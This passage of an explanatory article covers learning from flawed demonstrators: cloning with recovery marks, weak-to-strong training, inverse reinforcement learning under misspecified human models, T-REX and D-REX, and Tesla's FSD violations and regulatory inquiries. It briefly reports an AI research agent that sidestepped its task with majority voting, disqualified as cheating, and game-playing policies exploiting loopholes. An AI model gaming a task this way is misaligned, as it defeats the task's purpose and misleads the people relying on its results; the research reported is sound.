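
The approach to a mistake gets a low weight because the estimate falls, and the recovery gets a high weight because it rises again. Qin and colleagues compared this with plain cloning and with weights from a similar network trained without the marks. They ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm:

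| Task | Plain cloning | Weights without marks | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Twenty trials are few for each task, but the order was the same on all four tasks. The weights also support the explanation. Plain cloning gives every action a weight of 1. In recordings where people had separately labelled the bad actions, those actions had an average weight of 0.54 without the marks and 0.11 with them.

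Qin and colleagues list some patterns that the method may not handle, such as a correction that fails or an operator who tries several things to see what works. More fundamentally, the operator has to notice the mistake. A driver who rolls through a stop sign, whether by choice or because they never saw it, doesn't reverse and try again, so there is no recovery to mark. ReTVL therefore finds only departures from what the demonstrator intended.

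Selection can leave another kind of gap when a demonstrator always fails in certain conditions, because keeping only the successes leaves no examples of those conditions. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching*, faced this problem with a simulated robot that catches flying objects. Their demonstrator was itself a policy, trained by trial and error with information the learner would not have. When it missed a catch, they replayed the same throw and replaced the arm movements just before contact with variations on movements that had worked elsewhere. They added a variation to the training data only if the whole catch succeeded, including under errors of the size a learner typically makes. The learner ended up catching more reliably and more softly than its demonstrator.

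This repair depended on repeating a throw exactly and defining a successful catch precisely. Both are easy in a simulator, but drivers' logs provide neither exact repeats nor a precise definition of success.

### Students of weaker teachers

In *weak-to-strong training*, a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one. Researchers study it partly because people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people. Burns and others introduced the problem in 2023. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they found that a GPT-4-level model that learned only from a GPT-2-level model made up a substantial fraction of the difference between the two.

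The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same student gets when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60 per cent, a student score of 70 and a ceiling of 80, the PGR is 0.5, because the student closes half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that reproduces all its teacher's errors has a PGR of 0.

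Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. One way to keep it from copying the errors is to stop training early. In the mathematical model of *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student first learns the simpler components of the teacher's behaviour, which include the true pattern, and has barely learned the more complicated ones when training stops. Another way is *regularization*, a penalty that discourages the student from fitting every detail.

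How much these measures help depends on the kind of error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's *variance*, errors that would change if the teacher had trained on another sample, from its *bias*, errors that would stay the same. These correspond roughly to slips and systematic errors. The paper shows that if the teacher is badly tuned and variance dominates, a student of the right size with the right penalty can always reduce its error faster than the teacher does as data grows. If bias dominates, this is possible only in some settings. It is never possible if the teacher is already tuned as well as possible.

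The best experimental results so far come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

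Several of the agents' methods use what the student has already learned to decide which of the teacher's labels to rely on. One that reached 0.93 looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones, and gives very little weight to labels that conflict with that direction. Another, which reached 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and uses the student's own prediction in those cases. Because the student learned from other text, it can correct errors peculiar to the teacher, but it is less likely to correct errors that were also common in that text.

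These methods also fail when the student knows too little. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved results by half a point, which was within noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the model's own opinion.

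One agent also rediscovered majority voting when it noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right. It told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified this as cheating because the student was supposed to learn from the teacher.

A designer with several weak teachers has to decide how much to trust each. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that weighting teachers by their own accuracy can be a poor choice when the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A teacher with large errors that the student cannot represent may therefore be more useful than one with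 small errors that the student inherits.

Li and Cai also prove that a designer cannot always find the right weights by comparing the teachers' answers. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not which errors they share. The proof uses two teachers and two possible worlds. Each teacher gives the same answers in both worlds, but the truth is different. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, and the designer cannot work out which world it is from any amount of unlabelled data.

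Correct labels can reveal mistakes that the demonstrators share. In the stop sign example, a few crossings labelled by somebody who has read the traffic code would show that rolling through is a fault, while more recordings of the same drivers would not. For the students that Li and Cai study, the number of correct labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many independent questions the teachers' answers leave open. With *m* teachers, there are at most *m* − 1 such questions, however large the student is.

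## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from flawed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind a demonstrator's actions, whereas averaging and weighting change how often a learner copies each action. The designer first assumes a model of the demonstrator, a rule that links each possible goal to the behaviour it would produce. The algorithm then finds the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. It plans behaviour to maximise that reward, often using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error.

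The assumed model determines what the algorithm can treat as a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common choices. The *optimality* model assumes that demonstrators always take the best action. The *maximal causal entropy* model assumes that they trade reward off against keeping their actions as random as possible. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

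$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible. The parameter β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best one. With two actions and β = 1, the demonstrator picks the worse action about 27 per cent of the time if its *Q* is lower by 1, and about 0.7 per cent of the time if its *Q* is lower by 5.

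Suppose a driver stops at 99 stop signs and rolls through the hundredth because a foot slips off the brake. Under the optimality model, both actions must have been the best available, so the only reward functions that fit make stopping and rolling equally good. A planner that maximises such a reward could choose either. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the inferred reward for stopping is higher than for rolling by ln 99, or about 4.6, so the planner stops every time.

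The Boltzmann model can explain a mistake as noise only if the mistake is rare. If people often do something that is bad for them, the reward function inferred with this model will represent it as not bad for them.

### Two readings of the same drivers

For the 100 drivers at the stop sign, dividing the formula for rolling by the formula for stopping removes the denominators:

$$\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = e^{\beta\,(Q_{\text{roll}} - Q_{\text{stop}})} = \frac{70}{30}$$

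With β = 1, the difference in value is ln(7/3), about 0.85, in favour of rolling. Another β would change the size of the difference but not its sign. The planner therefore rolls every time, as it would if it followed a majority vote.

Now suppose the designer believes that drivers are hasty. On reflection they would rather stop, but the impatience of the moment adds 1.5 to the appeal of rolling. The 0.85 in the data is then the sum of the drivers' real preference and this bias:

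$$(Q_{\text{roll}} - Q_{\text{stop}}) + 1.5 = 0.85$$

The real preference is −0.65, so stopping is better by 0.65 and the planner stops every time.

Both models predict that 70 per cent of drivers will roll. A million more recordings would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help divide it. The car will stop if the assumed bias is above 0.85 and roll if it is below.

The designer needs some fact from outside the recordings. For example, the designer might have a test course where stopping and rolling are known to be worth the same to the drivers. If they rolled 82 per cent of the time there, the bias would be ln(82/18), or about 1.5. To use that figure on public roads, the designer would still have to assume that people are equally hasty in both places.

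### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person does in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner can be defined that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Without further assumptions, any policy the learner adopts could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

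Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Take a driver who rolls through every empty stop sign. Three descriptions are very short:

- The driver wants nothing and rolls out of fixed habit.
- The driver gains a point for each roll and always takes the points.
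- The driver loses a point for each roll and always chooses the worst option.

Each absurd description needs little more than a record of what the driver does. A believable description would say that the driver wants to arrive soon and unhurt, but it would also have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this extra information makes the believable description longer than the absurd ones, and they cite supporting evidence such as people's disagreement about what counts as rational.

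Their argument about opposites is firmer. One can take the believable description, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so one can't use simplicity to tell a driver's goals from their exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. The result applies to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program, and ordinary programming languages can do this.

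Yet people routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

### Temptation, ignorance and unnoticed options

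Researchers can supply such assumptions by building known human biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward that is *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but takes the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day comes. A smoker who wants to quit is in a similar position every day. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise would infer that the smoker values smoking.

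They tested the model on a simulated person who walks through a small town to lunch. In three episodes, the person ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. On the way to the café, the person took a longer route that did not pass the doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model with the bias can explain the detour as avoiding temptation, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is not a clear majority, but many of these people evidently did not judge the person's preference by which place they chose more often.

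The inference depends on the detour, which a count of lunches would leave out. Driving logs might contain similar evidence, such as drivers setting out early when they could, apparently to avoid having to hurry. The experiment used human judgement as its standard, so it shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble the ones people make about each other, which can be wrong.

Evans and colleagues also let the simulated person have false beliefs. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may like noodles and not know that it's closed. Similarly, the drivers who miss the sign behind the hedge roll through because they believe there is no sign.

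*Misspecification* is the general name for a mismatch between the assumed demonstrator and the real one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the case where the learner is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts and the customer notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. A learner that assumes the customer saw both concludes that the customer likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a learner that assumes every driver saw the sign would infer that the drivers at the hedge considered stopping and rejected it.

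In simulations on four grid maps, the researchers generated random mismatches of five kinds. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the error was often too small to change the best plan. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option either way and mismatches in both directions are equally likely.

The learner did much worse when it both wrongly believed the person had considered the best option and did not know about some of the options the person had considered. In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of the true reward. In a separate example, a simulated person considered only routes to a goal square, all of which crossed lava. The learner assumed the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and so inferred a badly wrong reward.

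### Learning the bias from data

A designer who does not know the demonstrators' biases could try to learn them along with the goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network to fit whatever bias the demonstrators have.

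Assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks does not avoid the impossibility result, because a person could still be minimising a reversed reward in every task. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. One version of their method first learned the planner from tasks where the goal was known. The other started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

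They tested both on random 14 × 14 grid maps with 8,000 demonstrations from each of 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six kinds had no noise: one planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or gave too much weight to immediate rewards in one of two ways. The other six planned in the same ways, with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the true reward a perfect planner earns when it plans for the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum possible.

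| How the network obtained its model of the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. With perfect demonstrators, the network without a starting assumption predicted 72.4 per cent of their actions on maps with rearranged walls, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started from perfect planning. But the more accurate network had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, so a designer who chose between the two by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

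Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was small compared with what was lost by using a neural network, which plans only approximately. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner with a fixed assumption scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known goals. Their full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better for all six kinds. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did worse for five of the six kinds. When the demonstrators' only flaw was Boltzmann noise, it scored 8.7 per cent and the network scored 91.4 per cent. Human demonstrators are noisy, so learning the bias looks more promising than Shah and colleagues suggested, but it still needs known goals or a good starting assumption.

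### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

People who sometimes make mistakes are often easier to learn from than perfectly rational people. At the stop sign, a perfectly rational driver rolls every time whether rolling is slightly better or far better. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 rolls 52 per cent of the time if rolling is better by 0.1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3. How often this less reliable driver rolls therefore reveals the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

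In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational demonstrator in 20 small random decision problems. When the learner knew the type and strength of the demonstrator's bias, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about the goal than rational behaviour did, given enough data and a suitable strength of bias.

The same thing happened in a driving simulator. The simulated driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the goal, so its driving removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty about the goal (0.004 out of 1.39, measured in natural logarithms). A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. This driving was more dangerous, but it removed about half of the uncertainty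 (0.70).

To benefit from a bias, the learner has to model it correctly. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators. When the learner assumed Boltzmann-rationality but the demonstrators had other biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. For short-sighted demonstrators, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better.

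### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behaviour is exact, so inverse reinforcement learning is useful only if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that they can lead to large ones. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator who is almost identical to the model but for whom the squared error between the inferred and true rewards exceeds half of its largest possible value.

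The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings. Suppose the log contains a steering angle of 3.217 degrees. A demonstrator with a certain goal could be enormously more likely than the model predicts to steer within a tiny interval around that angle, and behave as predicted otherwise. The interval is so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the recorded angle falls inside it, so the model gives that angle the wrong weight as evidence about the goal.

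Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a particular recording so closely. Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result that excludes such cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving *D* halves the bound. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward grows, further growth does not make it more attractive again. Many ordinary biases meet this condition, but the researchers give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

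The researchers tested the relationship in simulations and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a cloned policy on all the players' games to represent the human player, then gave the learner a range of player models, from a near-perfect player to the clone itself. The error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps as the model came closer to the clone. This suggests that gradual improvements to the model can help, though in practice a designer would not have the correct model to move towards.

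A small error in the reward can also reverse a decision. If 52 per cent of drivers roll, the Boltzmann model gives rolling a reward 0.08 higher than stopping, but with an unnoticed haste bias of 0.1, stopping was really better by 0.02. The wrong choice loses little at that one crossing. However, Hong and colleagues warn that some new environments can amplify small differences between rewards, so they measured errors in the reward itself instead of in later performance.

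Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which demonstrator errors each standard model can tolerate, given unlimited data, and still infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model succeeds if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state, however the other actions are distributed, but fails if a worse action is the most common in any state. If drivers would do better to stop, the model therefore succeeds when they roll less than 50 per cent of the time and fails when they roll more often than that. The optimality model tolerates no deviation, as in the example of the driver with a single slip.

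A stricter test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. The Boltzmann model passes only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the model's sole error is in β. The maximal causal entropy model likewise passes only if its sole error is in the weight on randomness.

None of the three models is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about how much the demonstrator discounts the future, or about how actions lead to new states. Suppose rolling through a stop gains a driver 1 now and brings a penalty of 1.2 one step later. A driver who multiplies later penalties by 0.8 values this one at 0.96, and so rolls. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers that the penalty must be less than about 1.01, because it underestimates how much the driver discounts the future. At a factor of 0.99, the real penalty would count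 as 1.19, and the driver would have done better to stop. Skalse and Abate require exact agreement, so a slightly wrong discount may still give a policy that is nearly right.

### Rankings and how learners surpass their demonstrators

Another source of outside information is somebody who can say which demonstrations are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings in a method called T-REX. A network gives each state a reward, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of these rewards over demonstration *i*. The model of the person who ranks the demonstrations is again a Boltzmann formula:

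$$P(j \text{ ranks above } i) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrators' level. T-REX instead trains a network to make the given rankings of the demonstrations probable, so the network rewards whatever the better demonstrations have more of. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy with a high total reward. If one simulated runner covers 10 metres and a higher-ranked one covers 20, the network may learn to reward distance, and the policy can then reach 40.

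*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which produces the rankings automatically. D-REX clones the demonstrators' behaviour, runs the clone with increasing proportions of random actions, and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. T-REX then learns from these rankings.

Both methods did well on Atari video games. The demonstrations came from partially trained game-playing programs, and each method's score is the best average from three training runs. The two methods learned from different demonstrations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

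| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

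T-REX surpassed the best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and with two simulated robots. The Q*bert scores call for caution because the T-REX policy found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained, and D-REX used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Hero, the reward T-REX learned did not carry over to new situations, and the policy scored zero.

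T-REX can work even when the rankings contain some errors. Online workers who compared videos of the demonstrations agreed with the true ranking for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrators in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of human beginners, ranked by their true scores, it beat the best recording in three of five cases.

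For D-REX, Brown and colleagues also proved that a learner will outperform its demonstrators if they fall short of the best possible performance by more than a certain margin, which grows with the errors in the learned reward and in the planning. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to surpass, provided the learner can still infer what they were trying to do.

The two methods can lead to opposite results at the stop sign. Somebody who ranks by the traffic code puts the 30 stops above the 70 rolls, so T-REX learns to reward stopping and the car always stops. D-REX starts from a clone that rolls 70 per cent of the time and adds noise, which weakens the demonstrators' bad habits as well as their skills. With entirely random actions, the car rolls only 50 per cent of the time. Rolling is therefore more common in the runs that D-REX ranks higher, so the method learns to reward rolling at this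 crossing.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions the assumption that more noise always means worse performance, particularly in complex tasks, and points out that a reward function fixed in advance can misdirect the policy in states the demonstrations did not cover. Its method infers how skilled each demonstrator is without human rankings. This saves people the work of ranking, but it also removes the outside standard that lets T-REX favour the behaviour of a law-abiding minority.

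### Faults that become goals

The table compares cloning with two versions of inverse reinforcement learning at the stop sign, both with a Boltzmann model and β = 1.

| Share of drivers who roll | Cloned policy | Planner, no bias assumed | Planner, haste bias of 1.5 assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | rolls 10% of the time | always stops | always stops |
| 70% | rolls 70% of the time | always rolls | always stops |
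| 90% | rolls 90% of the time | always rolls | always rolls |

Correcting for a bias can also introduce a fault. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers continue through an amber light because braking hard would risk a collision from behind. If a designer applies the same correction for haste here, the car will brake and risk that collision.

Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage when a fault is confined to a few places. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of drivers rolled at ordinary crossings and 80 per cent at the one with the hedge, and a car that could tell the crossings apart drove past the hidden sign. A designer who infers goals can require the value of stopping to be the same at every stop sign. If 90 of 100 recordings come from ordinary crossings, 17 of the 100 drivers rolled, so the inferred value of stopping exceeds that of rolling by ln(83/17), or about 1.6, and the car stops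 at the hedge too if it can detect the sign.

An inferred goal also applies in situations that no driver faced. If the goal is to stop at the line, the car can brake harder when it approaches too fast, as long as the planner has a model of how the car responds to its brakes or can learn one through trial and error.

A wrongly inferred goal causes more trouble than a copied habit because it also guides behaviour in new situations. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of drivers rolled when a police car stood at the corner and 82.5 per cent when it didn't. If the designer assumes the drivers had no bias, the inferred reward is 1.39 higher for stopping when the police are there and 1.55 higher for rolling when they are not. These recordings show only how the two actions compare at each crossing, so the designer has to choose a baseline. If stopping counts as zero everywhere, a crossing without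 police is worth 1.55 and one with police is worth zero. A planner that chooses its own route would then take any detour that reduces its reward by less than 1.55 to reach a crossing without police, even if none of the 100 drivers ever took a detour to avoid them.

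## Traffic violations in cars trained on human driving

Tesla trains its driving software partly on recordings of its customers' driving, and cars running that software have exceeded speed limits, entered junctions on red and driven on the wrong side of the road. The cars may have picked up these habits from customers, as the car in the stop sign example did, but driving software can also break traffic rules for several other reasons. For most of the reported violations, the public evidence is not enough to tell which reason applies.

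### Customers' video and five-star drivers

For years, Tesla's engineers wrote rules for the car to follow, such as stopping at a red light and keeping to the middle of the lane. Walter Isaacson describes the move towards imitation in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, in passages that Greenspun quotes on his blog. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff explains in them that the car now also relied on a neural network that learned from millions of examples of human driving. By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and it became very good after about one and a half million.

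Most of these customers were just driving somewhere, and Tesla did not want to imitate everything they did. Shroff says the company used data from people only "when they handled a situation well". Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched the videos and graded them. Elon Musk, who runs the company, told the labellers to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

This grading is a simple version of the weighting described earlier, with a weight of 1 for clips that pass and 0 for the rest. It should remove many slips, because a labeller can see a late swerve or a sudden stop. Its effect on accepted violations depends on what the labellers count as good driving, and passengers may give five stars to a driver who keeps up with traffic at 10 km/h over the limit.

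In the stop sign example, a scorer who applied the traffic code made the cloned car roll through the sign less often than the drivers did, while a scorer who valued a smooth ride made it roll through more often. Shroff's description is consistent with either standard.

Tesla now also uses professional demonstrators. In *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for European regulators, Tesla reports that trained operators have driven almost 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect "Golden Manual" training data. People paid to demonstrate good driving probably break fewer rules than ordinary motorists. How much this improves the car depends on how much of the training data they supply and how strictly they follow the rules.

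### A rolling stop written in code

The best-known rolling stops by Tesla's software came from a feature that engineers programmed deliberately, not from imitation. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software let them pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. The feature worked only if the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and every road leading into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update and said it knew of no related crashes.

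A log from one of these cars would look much like the logs of the 70 drivers, with a slow roll across the line when nobody else is around. The engineers may well have had human custom in mind when they wrote the rule. Even so, it was removed by deleting a few lines of code, and better training data would not have removed it.

In the 2019 crash that led to the Benavides verdict, a Tesla on Autopilot drove past a stop sign. This crash also happened before the change Isaacson describes.

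### Permission to exceed the limit

European Union law lets regulators exempt new technology from vehicle rules it cannot meet. Tesla prepared its evidence page to support such exemptions for FSD (Supervised), the version that a human driver must watch at all times. Tesla says the neural network at the core of the system learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and learns traffic rules and signals in the process. Tesla argues that such a system is incompatible with regulations designed for deterministic, rule-based software.

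The last of the five exemptions Tesla requested would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic. Speeding to keep up with traffic is an accepted violation, and Tesla, as the designer, openly asked for permission to include it.

To support this request, Tesla studied 708 random samples of driving by its European test cars. In every sample, the car was already exceeding the speed limit its software had determined, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way ahead of or behind it. Tesla then excluded low speeds, which left 680 samples. In 98 per cent of these, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median, but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

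Because Tesla selected only moments when the car was over its detected limit, these figures cannot show how often that happens. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, since a car stuck behind another cannot go faster than the one ahead for long. The study also uses other drivers as its standard, so a car that does 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone passes if everyone else does the same. Similarly, a cloned policy that makes rolling stops 70 per cent of the time passes a test against drivers who do so about as often.

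Tesla also gives two reasons for the extra speed. The exemption request cites matching the traffic, but the study concludes that the "vision max speed" function corrects for speed limits the software got wrong. If the software determines a limit of 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 70, a car doing 65 is not speeding. The study measures speed against the limit the software had determined, so it does not show how many of the 708 samples were real violations.

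### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had fewer major collisions per mile in 2025 than Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The rate was 69 per cent lower on arterial roads, 50 per cent lower on urban collector roads and 40 per cent lower on small local roads.

Tesla acknowledges it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD on mainly when driving is easy, so Tesla describes the comparison as observational, not causal. It also credits part of the result to the supervising driver, who can take over when the software makes a mistake, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the US vehicle safety regulator that cited a Reuters investigation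 and argued that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics.

In Europe, Tesla's test cars drove about a million miles on FSD without a collision that the company attributed to the software. That distance is too short to establish much. Tesla's worldwide figure is one major collision per 5.3 million miles, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). At that rate, a car would drive a million miles without a major collision about 83 per cent of the time.

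Collision rates are a poor measure of how well a car obeys the law, because most violations hurt nobody. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more relevant. The car faced 2,707 stop signs, and the safety driver had to intervene at 191 of them. The pass rate of 92.9 per cent was the second lowest among 24 types of situation, although Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. The 191 failures may include both rolling stops and missed signs, but the totals don't separate them.

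In school zones, the car passed 649 of 652 tests. Tesla counts a test as failed only if the safety driver intervenes, so the result depends partly on how much speeding that driver tolerates.

### The American inquiries

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Full Self Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) summarises the 58 incidents known at the time, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

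The reports mostly describe cars that entered junctions on red or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. At least some of these cars appear to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

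By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, the agency had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports that Tesla had filed under a standing federal order. Several reports can concern the same incident, and a complaint is only an allegation. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency also extended the definition of the alleged defect to violations at railway crossings.

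NHTSA asked what the software had detected before each crash, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car had planned to do. It also requested timelines starting 30 seconds before the first violation, a list of relevant design changes, and Tesla's view of the causes. In its 11 numbered requests, NHTSA did not ask which recordings the network learned from or how Tesla selected them, though some requests are broad enough that a full answer might mention training data.

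The Sina article reports that Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026, partly because it had to review about 8,313 records by hand. As of 2 September 2026, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

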